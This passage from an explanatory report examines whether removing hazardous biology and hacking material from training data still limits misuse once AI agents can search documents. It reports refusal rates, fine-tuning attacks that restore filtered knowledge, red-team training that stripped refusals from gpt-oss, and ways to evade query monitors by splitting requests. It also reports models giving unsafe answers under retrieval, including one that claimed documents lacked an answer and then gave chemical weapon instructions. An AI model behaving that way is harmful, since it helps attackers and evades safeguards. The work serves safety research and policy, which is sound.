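A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

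The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25% in both versions.

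| Filter | Sensitive biology, options shown (%) | Sensitive biology, options hidden (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the last phase of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They stayed well above chance when the options were shown, so they either kept some of the knowledge or found other clues to the answers. Filtering hardly changed their general ability. However, the unfiltered model also had little knowledge of sensitive biology, so the experiment can't show how much a filter would remove from a far more capable model.

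O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of sensitive papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology.

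The resistance is less impressive in absolute terms, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training material than computing power. The WMDP questions and papers, which cover several fields, cost more than $200,000 to put together.

### Putting the missing facts in the context

An attacker who has the right document can put it in the model's context instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the context, the models trained on filtered data did well, and so did the model trained on unfiltered data.

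This is strong evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads, but the task was about as easy as possible. The researchers supplied the right abstract, and each question needed only one fact from it. In a real project, an agent would have to find many documents and work out how they fit together. A filtered model might also lack the knowledge to search well, just as a model that doesn't know what "DE bearing" means may look for the wrong part. Filtering could therefore make dangerous searches less effective, but this experiment involved no searching.

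Adding circuit breaking to the filter made the models fail the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Using the filter with circuit breaking may work better for a company that hosts its model and doesn't let users fine-tune it.

### Search helped more with biology than with hacking

OpenAI tested a similar attack before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained it to stop refusing and to browse the web while it worked on biology problems.

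The model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, and the researchers attributed most of the improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. It still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. On four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

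Halving the biology text seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction, got similar biology scores. This roughly matches Kandpal's results for BLOOM, whose accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, halving the documents would lower accuracy by about three points. A filter has to remove nearly all the documents about a fact to keep a model from learning it.

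Browsing helped little with hacking. In competition-style security challenges, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something helpful only 4% of the time. However, Wallace and colleagues had blocked websites that published solutions, so an attacker facing a well-documented flaw might benefit more from searching. Retrieved documents are unlikely to fix the model's usual problems, which were poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early.

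Filtering may also be less effective against hacking skills. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material related to cyberattacks before it released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), it took the material out of both the training text and the practice environments for reinforcement learning. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

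| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5 |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts that only a few documents contain, and the Moonshot result fits that. An attacker could also download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the test.

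### Harmless documents can weaken refusals

Retrieval can also make a model more likely to answer dangerous questions, even if the documents contain nothing dangerous. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once without retrieval and once with the five top-ranked paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a separate model judged whether the answers were unsafe. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with retrieval. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the 11 models.

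| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Gemma looks safer with harmless documents, but it was also bad at using documents and refused 22% of ordinary questions.

Only 5.3% of the searches returned a paragraph with harmful information, so most of the unsafe answers came from harmless ones. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate with retrieval was

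$$0.947\times7.9\%+0.053\times31.5\%=7.5\%+1.7\%=9.2\%$$

Removing every harmful paragraph from the corpus would have lowered that rate only to about 7.9%.

Sometimes the model used harmless text for a harmful purpose. For example, it used a document on countering climate-change denial to write a speech promoting it. In other cases it added unsafe information it had learned in training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers plain questions better than requests to summarise sources. If so, filtering the training data should help, because a filtered model has less dangerous knowledge to add.

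In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in agents that chose whether to search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of the time without retrieval, 68% with access to Wikipedia and 57% with access to the web. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, retrieving a single document caused most of the decline, and a more accurate search didn't reverse it. The researchers conclude that retrieved text weakens refusals largely regardless of what it contains.

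A newer experiment contradicts that conclusion. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves and varied only how relevant they were. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The table shows how often the models answered correctly, in per cent.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
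|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Unrelated documents made every model safer, so adding retrieved text does not by itself weaken refusals. But the models often replied that the documents didn't contain the answer instead of refusing to help. That kind of safety disappears once a search finds a page that has the answer.

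When models had documents on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, automated judges rated three of them about as harmful as without documents or less so, Phi-4 slightly more harmful, and Qwen much more harmful. Qwen refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents, but when it had documents on the topic, it said they lacked the answer and then gave instructions from its own knowledge. The three judges agreed only moderately, so the exact rates are uncertain, but all of the models were most harmful when a document contained the answer.

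Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' rules. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on larger models. It tested models that handle images as well as text. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. The tools went beyond retrieval, so we can't tell how much of the increase a search tool alone would cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots.

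### What an agent adds to a search engine

If a dangerous document is easy to find, a person can find it without a language model. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection themselves and conclude that a model with a search tool is likely to offer limited extra help in such cases.

But connecting and understanding several papers may be harder than finding one, and an agent can help with that too. It can run dozens of searches, link papers that use different terms for the same thing, and explain them to someone who couldn't follow the originals. Repeated searching helped GPT-5 a lot on BrowseComp-Plus, and it should also work for scientific papers.

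The best test of the objection is to compare novices who have only the internet with novices who also have language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on computer-based tasks, such as answering questions about virology and solving design problems. The 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9).

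Novices using the models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably makes the novices look better than they were. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, which suggests an agent could be more useful to a novice if it needed less direction. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

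The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

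So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

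The objection is therefore stronger for laboratory work than for planning and analysis. But both trials used models from 2025, and a newer agent might make fewer mistakes with the details. Neither trial separated what the models found by searching from what they already knew. To test whether retrieval undoes filtering, researchers would have to compare novices using a filtered model with search, novices using an unfiltered model with search, and novices with only the internet.

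### Controls and their costs

A company can filter its search index the same way a developer filters training data. How much this hinders legitimate research depends on how precise the filter is. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist that caught 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. When they added a classifier with a lenient setting, the filter removed only 0.9%. Filtering an index with the blocklist alone would hide about one document in twelve, including many that vaccine researchers and doctors need.

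Removing a paper from an index can also do more harm than removing it from the training data, because a model can learn general biology from thousands of other papers, but a scientist looking for one particular result may have no substitute. A filtered index also only restricts agents that can't search elsewhere. An agent with access to the open web may find the same paper there.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer tiered access by keeping dual-use knowledge out of a model's training and connecting the model to a restricted database only for trusted users. The model's ability to use documents it never trained on, which otherwise defeats the filtering of training data, would then be an advantage. Circuit breaking would interfere with this because it stops the model from using sensitive documents even for trusted users.

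Someone would also have to decide whom to trust. A virologist at a large university could probably prove a legitimate need quickly, while an independent researcher or a scientist at a little-known institute might wait for weeks or be turned away. The scheme also works only if the provider controls both the model and the database, so it can't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model on documents they already have.

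Providers can also try to stop dangerous searches as they happen. The simplest method is to tell the agent to consider safety before it searches and again before it answers. When Yu and colleagues tried this with web search, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 57 to 73%, almost back to its level without retrieval, but Mistral's fell from 57 to 55%. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a training method that rewards safe queries and penalises unsafe ones. The method cut harmful outputs by more than 90% compared with an agent trained only to be useful, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The experiment used small models and an old copy of Wikipedia, where dangerous material is much rarer than on the open web.

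Monitoring users' queries can catch people whom the agent fails to refuse, but false alarms are a serious problem because so few biologists intend harm. Suppose one in 100,000 biology queries comes from someone planning an attack, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million queries, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so reviewers would read more than a thousand legitimate queries for each dangerous one. Those reviews could delay research and expose unpublished ideas. An attacker could also split a project into queries that each look innocent. Checking a user's whole search history would make this harder, but the provider would have to keep detailed records of what every scientist is working on.
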